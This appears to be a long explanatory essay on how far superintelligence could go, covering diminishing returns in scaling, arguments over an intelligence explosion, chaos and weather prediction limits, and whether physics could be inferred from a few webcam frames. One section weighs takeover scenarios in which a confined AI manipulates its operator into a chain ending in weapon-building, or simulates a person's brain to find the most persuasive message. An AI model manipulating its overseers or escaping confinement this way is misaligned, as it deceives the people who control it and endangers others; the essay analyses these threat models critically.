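| 0.05 | about a million times | 6 years |

Published estimates for large language models are near the bottom of the table. Each further halving multiplies the cost by the same factor, so progress can look steady while spending grows exponentially.

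The constant *E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited computation. For example, the coin in Yudkowsky's argument with Chollet lands heads 73 percent of the time. If the tosses have no other pattern, the best possible predictor always predicts heads and is wrong 27 percent of the time. A model that is wrong 35 percent of the time can therefore improve by at most eight percentage points. With α at 0.1, reducing its error to 31 percent would take a thousand times the original computation, and reducing it to 29 percent would take a million times the original amount.

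No mind could beat this ceiling with the same information. A camera that filmed each toss might lower the irreducible loss, however, because that loss depends on what the predictor can observe. A small fall in error can also matter a great deal. A system that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time, while one that makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps does so 90 percent of the time.

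Broad measures of AI ability show the same contrast between inputs and results. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over that period, each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of about 14 points.

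Whether that counts as slow depends on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The Elo scale is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly by its rating but exponentially by its odds. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, and overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

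### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The choice of scale matters for the most thorough philosophical attack on the intelligence explosion, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines could reach the human level, but he disputes that self-improvement would then carry them orders of magnitude further at an accelerating rate. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

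Thorstad argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually ends. A 1960 model fitted to world population growth predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

Thorstad also expects improvements to become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. An AI might search better, but he says the shortage of easy improvements doesn't depend on who is searching. Bottlenecks could also slow the process.

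His last objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

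Those gains are measured in Elo points for chess and Go, so Ord's argument weakens that part of the evidence. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential growth. One now exists, the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster.

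Thorstad's replies to the other side have held up better. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom had assumed that a roughly constant research effort kept doubling computers' power, but the effort behind Moore's law grew enormously. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a related point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that people who expect runaway improvement tend to treat the human level as its threshold.

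Diminishing returns make each step harder, but they don't set a ceiling. Thorstad accepts that they may not matter much for progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond the present. A system that only got that far could still outperform every human team.

### Generation time

Ord asks exactly what would have to happen for growth to run away. Models of self-improvement often use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

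where *A* is the ability of the AI. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *r* is even slightly above 1, it reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous. A real AI system has to design a successor, which must then be built and trained before the next round can start. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never fell below six months, ten years would contain at most twenty rounds. If ability started at 2 and every round squared it, after twenty rounds it would be a number with more than 300,000 digits, but still finite.

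He proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and ability to grow past every limit over those generations. If the generations last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, they all fit into four years, and a fixed gain in ability per generation is enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no gain per generation, however large, produces a singularity.

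Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. Some software around a model can be redesigned in seconds, but he expects such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off.

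It could level off for six reasons:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, and it could lose a game in which the other side started with a big enough advantage.
- Resources are finite. The sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
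- The best possible neural network may be far below what some other kind of program could do with the same computation.
- The training data may lack information about some skills, especially things that people don't put into words.
- Progress may stall earlier still, because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

Only the first is a ceiling on intelligence itself. Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would reach that ceiling, and then credit the resulting system with perfect rationality or unlimited knowledge. An explosion that stopped at one of the other limits could leave a system well short of that.

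### A measure can reach infinity

Some measures of ability could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures. A system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks between failures, and one that fails at one in a thousand averages a thousand. If a system stops failing altogether, its average becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen to 100 percent.

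Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's test would mean that a system could do the kinds of computer task in the test perfectly, at any length. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another might solve much harder problems with less computation.

Self-improvement could be fast even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

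### What would settle the question

For a few tasks, researchers can measure exactly how far performance falls short of perfect. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can count how often grandmasters and programs turn a winning position into a draw or a loss. Hardly any task of practical importance has a comparable set of known correct answers.

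Self-improvement is easier to test. A laboratory could hold its computing power fixed, let an AI system design its successor for several rounds, and record the gain from each round and the time it took. Shrinking gains would support Naam and Thorstad. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long each round takes, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter and how quickly.

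Neither record would reveal a distant ceiling. In the simplest model of growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a system has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is 1 percent slower than it would be without one. At 10 percent it is 10 percent slower, which would be very hard to notice in today's rough measurements of AI progress. If ability were growing tenfold a year at that point, the system would reach half the ceiling about a year later.

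## How far ahead can any mind predict?

Nobody knows how far intelligence can rise, but we can work out some limits on prediction with simple arithmetic. Laplace's demon is a hypothetical mind that foresees everything because it knows every law of physics, has complete data and can do unlimited calculation. People have raised three objections to it: some quantum events seem to be random, small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, and a predictor that is part of the universe can't predict everything about itself.

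### What each objection assumes

Physicists can calculate the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but on the standard view of quantum mechanics, no fact determines exactly when it will decay. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle also can't have an exact position and an exact velocity at once, so the complete data that Laplace's demon needs wouldn't exist.

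Some physicists nevertheless think the world is deterministic. In pilot-wave theory, the hidden positions of particles determine every outcome, but the theory also implies that nobody can learn those positions well enough to beat the quantum probabilities. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, but an observer still can't predict which one they will see.

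Quantum chance averages out in large objects, so it has little effect on them unless something magnifies it. In a sample of 10²⁰ radioactive atoms, for example, physicists can predict the number that decay in one half-life to about one part in ten billion.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This doesn't affect Laplace's demon, an imagined mind that knows the starting state exactly, but it limits any mind that has to measure. Heninger and Johnson therefore reply to Laplace that even if exact data would give an exact forecast, approximate data doesn't give an approximate one for long. They list several sources of error besides quantum effects, including the finite precision of instruments, heat, rounding in calculations, outside disturbances and theories that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions.

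David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, has shown that prediction would have a limit even in a classical universe with no chaos or quantum chance. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he concluded that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" even about such a universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version of his argument.

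Wolpert proves that every predictor has at least one fact it can't infer. He describes a predictor by the question it sets itself and the yes-or-no answer it gives, both of which are events in the universe's history. The predictor can infer a fact if it can set itself questions about that fact that the laws of physics guarantee it will answer correctly. It can't infer the fact "the predictor's answer is no", because it would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no. This would be true even with unlimited computing power or faster-than-light signals. The same proof covers observation and memory.

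A similar argument applies to two predictors, whom Marshall (2018) calls Bob and Alice in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*. Suppose each can choose a question independently of the other. Bob has to give the same answer as Alice, and Alice has to give the opposite of Bob's. They can't both succeed, however intelligent they are, so two rival superintelligences couldn't both predict each other perfectly.

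Wolpert calls some of these proofs "almost trivial". Aaronson said in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that the basic point had always seemed pretty obvious to him, and that Laplace would probably have agreed. The proof guarantees only one unpredictable fact, which concerns the predictor's own answer, so a machine could still forecast every comet and every storm. The result matters more in practice when people hear a forecast and react to it. If an AI tells a stubborn person which of two doors she will choose, she can choose the other. The AI could avoid this by keeping its forecast secret.

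Chaos and imperfect measurement together put the tightest limits on a superintelligence's forecasts. Chaos would limit anyone with imperfect instruments even if there were no quantum chance. Quantum chance would mostly affect atoms if there were no chaos. Wolpert's objection would hold even if the objections from chaos and quantum chance both failed, because it assumes only that the predictor is part of the universe, but it rules out less than either of them.

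### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster starts with an error of size ε, and errors in the system grow at a rate λ. After a time *t*, the error is

ε × e^(λ*t*).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, *T* is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no more accurate than guessing the system's long-run average.

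The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Making instruments ten times as precise adds 2.3/λ to the horizon, a hundredfold improvement adds only twice that, and a millionfold improvement adds six times as much. A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments or combine their readings more cleverly, but both would work by reducing ε, so the gains would still be logarithmic. Even a forecaster with a perfect model and unlimited computing power would still be limited to *T*.

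How much this matters depends on λ. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives rough figures for neurons and for the slow flow of rock in the earth's mantle. The weather row assumes that errors double every day.

| System | Time added by ten times the precision |
|---|---|
| Neurons, when they behave chaotically | under 2.3 seconds |
| Weather | 3.3 days |
| The earth's mantle, if it is chaotic | probably over 230,000 years |

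A chaotic system can therefore be perfectly predictable for any purpose that people care about, as long as its errors grow slowly enough.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's best-known example, published by AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces between three round discs without friction or loss of speed. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps *L* between them are 5 centimetres.

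Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance *b* apart. Because the disc is curved, they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, at least *b*/*R* apart. A reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*b*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least

2*bL*/*R* = 5*b*

apart. The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

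If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5¹² (about 244 million) times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the disc's radius, so if one ball were heading for the centre of the next disc, the other would miss it. After one more bounce, the error exceeds the disc's full width of 4 centimetres.

Each tenfold improvement in precision adds ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.43 bounces.

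| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹¹ metres | 13.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 21.9 |

Heninger says the uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but this is too strict for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second between bounces, the principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and physicists already measure the movements of mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors more precisely than that. The width of an atom is still a sensible practical limit, because the ball and the discs are made of vibrating atoms and don't have perfectly smooth surfaces. The correction hardly affects his conclusion, since ten million times the precision would make only ten more bounces predictable.

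### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best test of these ideas, because meteorologists have decades of forecasts to check. According to Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), the claim that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead comes from Jule Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. People often credit the claim to Edward Lorenz, who made the butterfly effect famous.

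In 2019 Penn State said that daily weather forecasts were reliable up to nine or ten days ahead, and that new technology could add four or five days over the coming decades. The estimate comes from *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, in which Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two global models to test the effect of cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size. Forecasts stayed useful for at most five days longer. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and the team defended it in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

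Starting data ten times as precise would extend a forecast by five days, which fits the formula if errors double about every day and a half. At that rate, a forecast for a particular day next year would need starting data about 10⁷¹ times as precise as today's, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the earth (about 10⁵⁰).

The formula may even overestimate how far ahead prediction is possible, because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Errors in a thunderstorm grow much faster than errors in a weather system a thousand kilometres across. Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) describes how errors grow in conventional models, which calculate the weather from the equations of physics. Tiny errors grow quickly where warm air rises and water vapour condenses, then spread to larger and larger scales, and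 affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

If this is right, each increase in the detail of measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling of detail adds one day and each further doubling adds 60 percent as much as the previous one. Infinitely many doublings would then add only two and a half days in total. Meteorologists call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect. No instrument could extend the forecast beyond it, whereas under the simple formula the horizon can grow without limit as long as the starting error keeps shrinking.

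Vonich and Hakim collect several estimates of the limit, to which the table adds their own result.

| Method | How far ahead forecasts have skill |
|---|---|
| Charney's five-day doubling time | about 2 weeks |
| Zhang's tenfold better starting conditions | about 15 days |
| Detailed physics models, compared with slightly altered copies of themselves | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
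| The average of many forecasts | up to about 23 days |
| Starting conditions adjusted with hindsight | 33 days |

### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They took the best available estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran a forecast from it, and compared the forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change the starting conditions to make the forecast more accurate, and repeated this many times with longer and longer forecasts.

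They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86 percent on average and by 77 percent in the worst case. They also adjusted 61 forecasts over 32 days, and these kept some skill for 33 days and practically useful skill for 27.5. The alterations were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere, so measurements alone couldn't have ruled out the altered starting conditions.

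Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather that followed to find these starting conditions, so their result isn't a forecast. A forecaster would have to find such conditions in advance, which is the difficult part. The result is also consistent with a chaotic atmosphere, because a perfect model started from the atmosphere's true state would predict the weather correctly however quickly errors grew.

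Their calculations show how precise the starting point has to be. With ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, they stopped at 14 days because longer periods needed finer and finer adjustments. They used about 16 digits to reach 32 days. When they compared GraphCast forecasts that began almost identically, the differences doubled about once a day after the first few days, a rate that multiplies an error about a billionfold in a month.

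The existence of such starting points for GraphCast is surprising because the model's grid cells were about 100 kilometres wide, too large to represent individual thunderstorms. If errors in those storms spoiled the large-scale forecast within two weeks, it is hard to see how any starting point could work for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

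Another possibility is that the alterations corrected GraphCast's own mistakes. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the altered starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model with a different design. Its errors fell most on day four, by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day. Some of the improvement therefore depended on GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather also couldn't use all of the altered data.

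Vonich and Hakim have since confirmed that the problem is serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted the model instead, and forecasts improved by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. The method may produce better estimates of the real atmosphere, but it still uses hindsight.

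### Do AI weather models contain the butterfly effect?

GraphCast's skill a month ahead is weak evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted if errors grow differently in the model. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that the AI models of the time couldn't reproduce the butterfly effect. Errors grew at about the same rate however small they started, which wrongly suggested that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. In 2026 Selz and Craig tested several newer models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small errors did grow faster, but only because of numerical noise.

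Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, because in the other three the small-scale differences were already about as large as they could get at the first step. The test covered only five days from a single starting date.

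Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the unrealistic growth of small errors in neural network forecasts to training data that leaves out small and fast processes. They trained networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables forecast them about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the complete data. But small errors grew realistically only in networks trained on complete or nearly complete data.

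The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts had skill for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew in a way that looked more like the butterfly effect, but skill lasted only 2 days. Part of the drop may be because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add error.

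Laplace's demon would know the past as well as the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run backwards, and it could work out the weather up to 6.5 days earlier, compared with 9.1 days for forward prediction. Running the equations of physics backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and tiny errors grow rapidly when a computer tries to reverse these processes.

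These results suggest that a forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail. They also show that estimates of what is impossible can be badly wrong. One study cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues estimated that forecasting weather from past examples alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data, but today's AI weather models train on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day very similar to today, while neural networks learn general patterns.

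Today's weather forecasts fall short of the atmosphere's ultimate limit on prediction. Saima May Sidik explains in the magazine Eos that measurement errors are still large enough to make the butterfly effect negligible by comparison. A superintelligence could therefore probably add several days to weather forecasts, and perhaps more if Vonich and Hakim are right about the atmosphere. There is no evidence that it could predict whether rain will fall on a particular afternoon next year.

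### From unpredictable systems to a limited AI

Heninger and Johnson draw a broader conclusion. In outline, their argument is:

1. Many tasks require an agent to predict the results of its actions.
2. Some of the systems involved are chaotic, including the weather and at least parts of the human brain.
3. No mind can predict the details of a chaotic system for long.
4. More intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns on tasks that depend on such details.

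The argument works well against stories in which an AI plans a long chain of events. In an example from AI Impacts, a confined AI says something that makes its operator use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets, and the resulting chain of events ends with factories building microscopic weapons. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point the chain would pass through something chaotic.

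Heninger also thinks chaos would make people harder to manipulate. An AI might try to simulate somebody's brain, test thousands of messages on the copy and send the one that worked best. But where the brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would start to behave differently from the original within about a second. He admits some behaviour is clearly predictable, and an AI may not need the details. If 900 out of 1,000 slightly different copies agreed to a request, the original would probably agree too.

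The more general reply is that statistics often stay predictable when individual events don't. A casino can't predict a spin of the roulette wheel, but on a wheel with a single zero it keeps, on average, one thirty-seventh of every even-money bet. A million one-dollar bets earn it about $27,000, and luck rarely changes the total by more than $2,000. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but point out that in more complicated ones the statistics can also change unpredictably.

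An agent can also choose plans that avoid the unpredictable parts. As Heninger himself explains, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. Because they don't rely on predicting how the ball will bounce between the discs, the limit of 12 bounces doesn't determine how many points they can score.

The strongest reply is that a forecaster has to get everything right at the start, while an agent that can act along the way only has to correct errors before they grow too large. Suppose a machine could nudge the pinball after every bounce and place it to within 0.2 millimetres, which is two million times the width of an atom. The error would grow to about 1 millimetre by the next disc, and the machine would correct it again. It could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. Engineers hold unstable plasma in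 place inside experimental fusion reactors in much the same way, by measuring it constantly and adjusting the magnetic fields.

Because the machine can't predict the ball's path far ahead, it needs sensors and physical reach to control it, in this case a camera that can follow the ball and something to push it with. It also has to keep correcting the ball's path. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new errors grew. An AI that could send only one message and never see the result couldn't make such adjustments.

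Finally, the limits that chaos puts on prediction don't show that a superintelligence couldn't achieve anything extraordinary. People can't predict the same chaotic world either, yet they have eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon, with the Apollo crews correcting their course on the way. To show that chaos would keep an AI near the human level, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the possible ways to predict or control the world. Nobody has shown this, and continuing progress in science suggests otherwise.

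Heninger and Johnson say that undoubtedly many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans, and Heninger thinks intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. They claim only that some particular forecasts are beyond any mind, and they are correct. That doesn't settle how much better than people an AI could forecast human affairs, because nobody has a reliable value of λ for an election or a war.

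### Forecasts without hindsight

Researchers could settle much of the dispute about weather by repeating Vonich and Hakim's experiment without hindsight. They would choose starting conditions using only the measurements available at the time, then publish forecasts for particular days three or four weeks ahead. If those forecasts were consistently more accurate than the seasonal average, the two-week limit would be wrong.

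Researchers could also take a global physics model detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms and cut its starting error tenfold several times. If every cut added the same number of days of useful forecast, the simple formula would be right, and forecasts could keep improving slowly for as long as instruments did. If each cut added less than the one before, there would be a fixed limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach. The test would be convincing only if the model's errors grew as real forecast errors do.

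How much chaos limits a superintelligence's plans depends largely on whether it can predict further ahead than the time between corrections. A plan that depends on the weather in three weeks can still work if somebody can revise the plan the day before. Chaos is a serious obstacle when a step depends on details beyond the prediction horizon and the AI can't observe the result, try again or choose another route. Anyone who says that chaos would stop a particular plan should be able to identify such a step.

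## How much can be learned from very little data?

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that must find the laws of motion from a few webcam frames, whereas a weather forecaster knows those laws but lacks precise measurements. People who argue about whether the superintelligence could succeed often mean different things by success. They may mean thinking of a law, ranking it above its rivals, or confirming it, and each of these takes more data than the one before.

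### The claim about the apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. By the third frame of video, it would be seriously considering general relativity, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He doesn't claim that three frames would prove general relativity. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame that showed how a blade of grass bends.

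The story is meant to make this plausible. The aliens' message reaches humanity as flickering stars that encode a picture of about 4.2 million bits, and more pictures follow years apart. People as intelligent as Einstein are common in the story, and physicists spend the wait looking for simple rules behind the picture. The second picture supports their guess that they are seeing objects in a five-dimensional space. They learn from the third how the objects accelerate, and the fourth adds little. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. Yet millennia later, the story's humans still don't fully know the aliens' physics.

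A summary from the wiki of the forum LessWrong, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that a huge team could use one or two frames to work out something like Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate. Positions alone wouldn't be enough for that, because two frames give a speed, three give an acceleration, and only a fourth can show whether the acceleration stays the same.

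### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, the theoretical method that AIXI uses to make predictions. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. It gives shorter programs more weight, as the Legg-Hutter score does with simpler environments, so a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). When new data arrives, programs that predicted something else drop out or lose weight.

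Suppose the data is "01" repeated ten times. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 15 bits, and a program that prints those twenty digits and then only zeros might take 35. Both fit the data, but the repeating program has about a million times the weight, so the reasoner expects the pattern to continue.

The same rule applies to theories of gravity. If *R* is a program based on relativity and *N* is one based on Newton's theory, the odds of *R* against *N* after a video are

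2^(−(ℓ_R − ℓ_N)) × P(video | *R*) / P(video | *N*).

The argument for Yudkowsky's claim is that theories of physics are short compared with videos, so a few frames could in principle contain far more information than anyone needs to choose between theories. If relativity took 50 more bits to write down than a rival theory, it would start at odds of about one to a quadrillion, but 50 bits of evidence in its favour would make the two equally likely. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds 7.4 million bits.

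Yudkowsky accepts some limits. A reasoner can't expect one new bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. A bit also carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. This last limit matters most for the apple, because seven million bits about the colour of its skin can't help a reasoner choose between two theories that predict the same colours.

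### titotal's investigation

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in 2023. He grants that the superintelligence could decode the image file and do any mathematics it needed. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the superintelligence could infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, because markings in the middle would shift more than markings near the edge. A third frame would show that speeds can change. After that, the information gained from each new frame drops quickly, and the thousandth frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing.

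Next, titotal looks for evidence of Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together, so a mind that knew nothing about the earth would take this as evidence against the law. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this because he understates the acceleration by a factor of ten.) He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the force between the apples. Henry Cavendish did measure such a force between two objects, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

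Several simpler theories fit the video as well as Newton's. The camera might be inside an accelerating rocket, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might carry some hidden property like electric charge. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple was just out of view. It also couldn't work out how the attraction changes with distance, because no webcam could distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law over a fall of one metre. Gravity would grow stronger by about 3 parts in 10 million under the first law and about 5 parts in 10 million under the second.

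Near the end, titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass he showed his readers are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity, so a mind that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

The trick shows that a picture alone can't prove which laws produced it, but Yudkowsky was writing about a real webcam. titotal also reads Yudkowsky as claiming that one picture of an apple and one of grass would give relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky only says that a superintelligence might guess it.

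### Seven parts in ten billion

Anyone can check whether three frames could favour relativity over Newton. The size of the relativistic correction at a distance *r* from a mass *M* is roughly

*GM* / (*rc*²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. At the earth's surface this comes to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7 parts in 10 billion.

At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, during which a dropped apple falls 2.2 centimetres. Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ on that distance by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about one 65-millionth of a pixel. The apple would have to fall about 1,400 kilometres before the difference reached one pixel.

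A much better camera wouldn't help, because the superintelligence doesn't know the exact strength of gravity where the apple is. It could make Newton's theory fit by adjusting its estimate of that strength in the tenth decimal place. Raising the apple by about two millimetres changes the strength of Newtonian gravity by as much. Both theories therefore make the video almost equally probable, so seeing it leaves the odds between them practically unchanged.

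Astronomers found evidence for relativity where the effects are larger or build up over time. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes two cases, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by the sun.

| Observation | Difference from Newton's theory | What it took to see it |
|---|---|---|
| An apple, over three frames | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres | Far beyond any webcam |
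| Mercury's orbit | 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) | Long telescope records |
| Starlight grazing the sun | about 0.9 arcseconds | Photographs of a total eclipse |

As a fraction of the whole motion, the relativistic correction is more than a hundred times larger for Mercury than for the apple, and it accumulates with every orbit. Relativistic effects close to the earth are still hard to measure. For example, the rotating earth drags space and time around with it very slightly, and physicists needed a satellite to make the most precise measurement of this effect so far, as Ars Technica's *An orbiting disco ball gave Einstein’s theory its most precise test yet* (2026) reported in July.

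### Listing, ranking and confirming

Solomonoff induction considers every theory that a program can express, so its hypotheses include relativity before the camera records anything. The claim that a superintelligence would list relativity as a hypothesis is therefore true but almost uninformative. As titotal points out, a monkey hitting random keys could also produce the right equations.

Ranking the theories is harder, because the apple's motion doesn't change the odds between Newton's theory and general relativity. The odds therefore depend on how much longer the program for relativity is. If it is 10 bits longer, the odds for relativity are 1 to 1,024, which a superintelligence might well consider worth its attention. If it is 100 bits longer, they are about 1 to 10³⁰. Nobody knows the actual difference in length, which, like the Legg-Hutter score, depends on the choice of reference computer.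 Newton's equations look much shorter, but a reasoner that already had special relativity and quantum theory might find general relativity surprisingly short, because physicists can derive it from a few assumptions about a particle that carries gravity.

One of titotal's rival theories, the accelerating rocket, also supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein started from the same idea, that a person in an accelerating lift couldn't distinguish its acceleration from gravity. A superintelligence that saw apples of different weights fall together, and wondered why gravity looks exactly like acceleration, would have Einstein's most important clue. It would still need a reason to think that light always travels at the same speed, which the apples' motion doesn't provide.

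Scientists also rank theories by more than their fit to the data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth was moving through the ether, a substance thought to carry light, and found none. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide its effect. Einstein explained the same result without the ether.

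To confirm a theory, scientists need observations that could have contradicted it. Science 2.0 points out that astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, so Einstein was explaining an old fact. He also made a new prediction, that starlight would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, and expeditions tested it during the eclipse of 1919.

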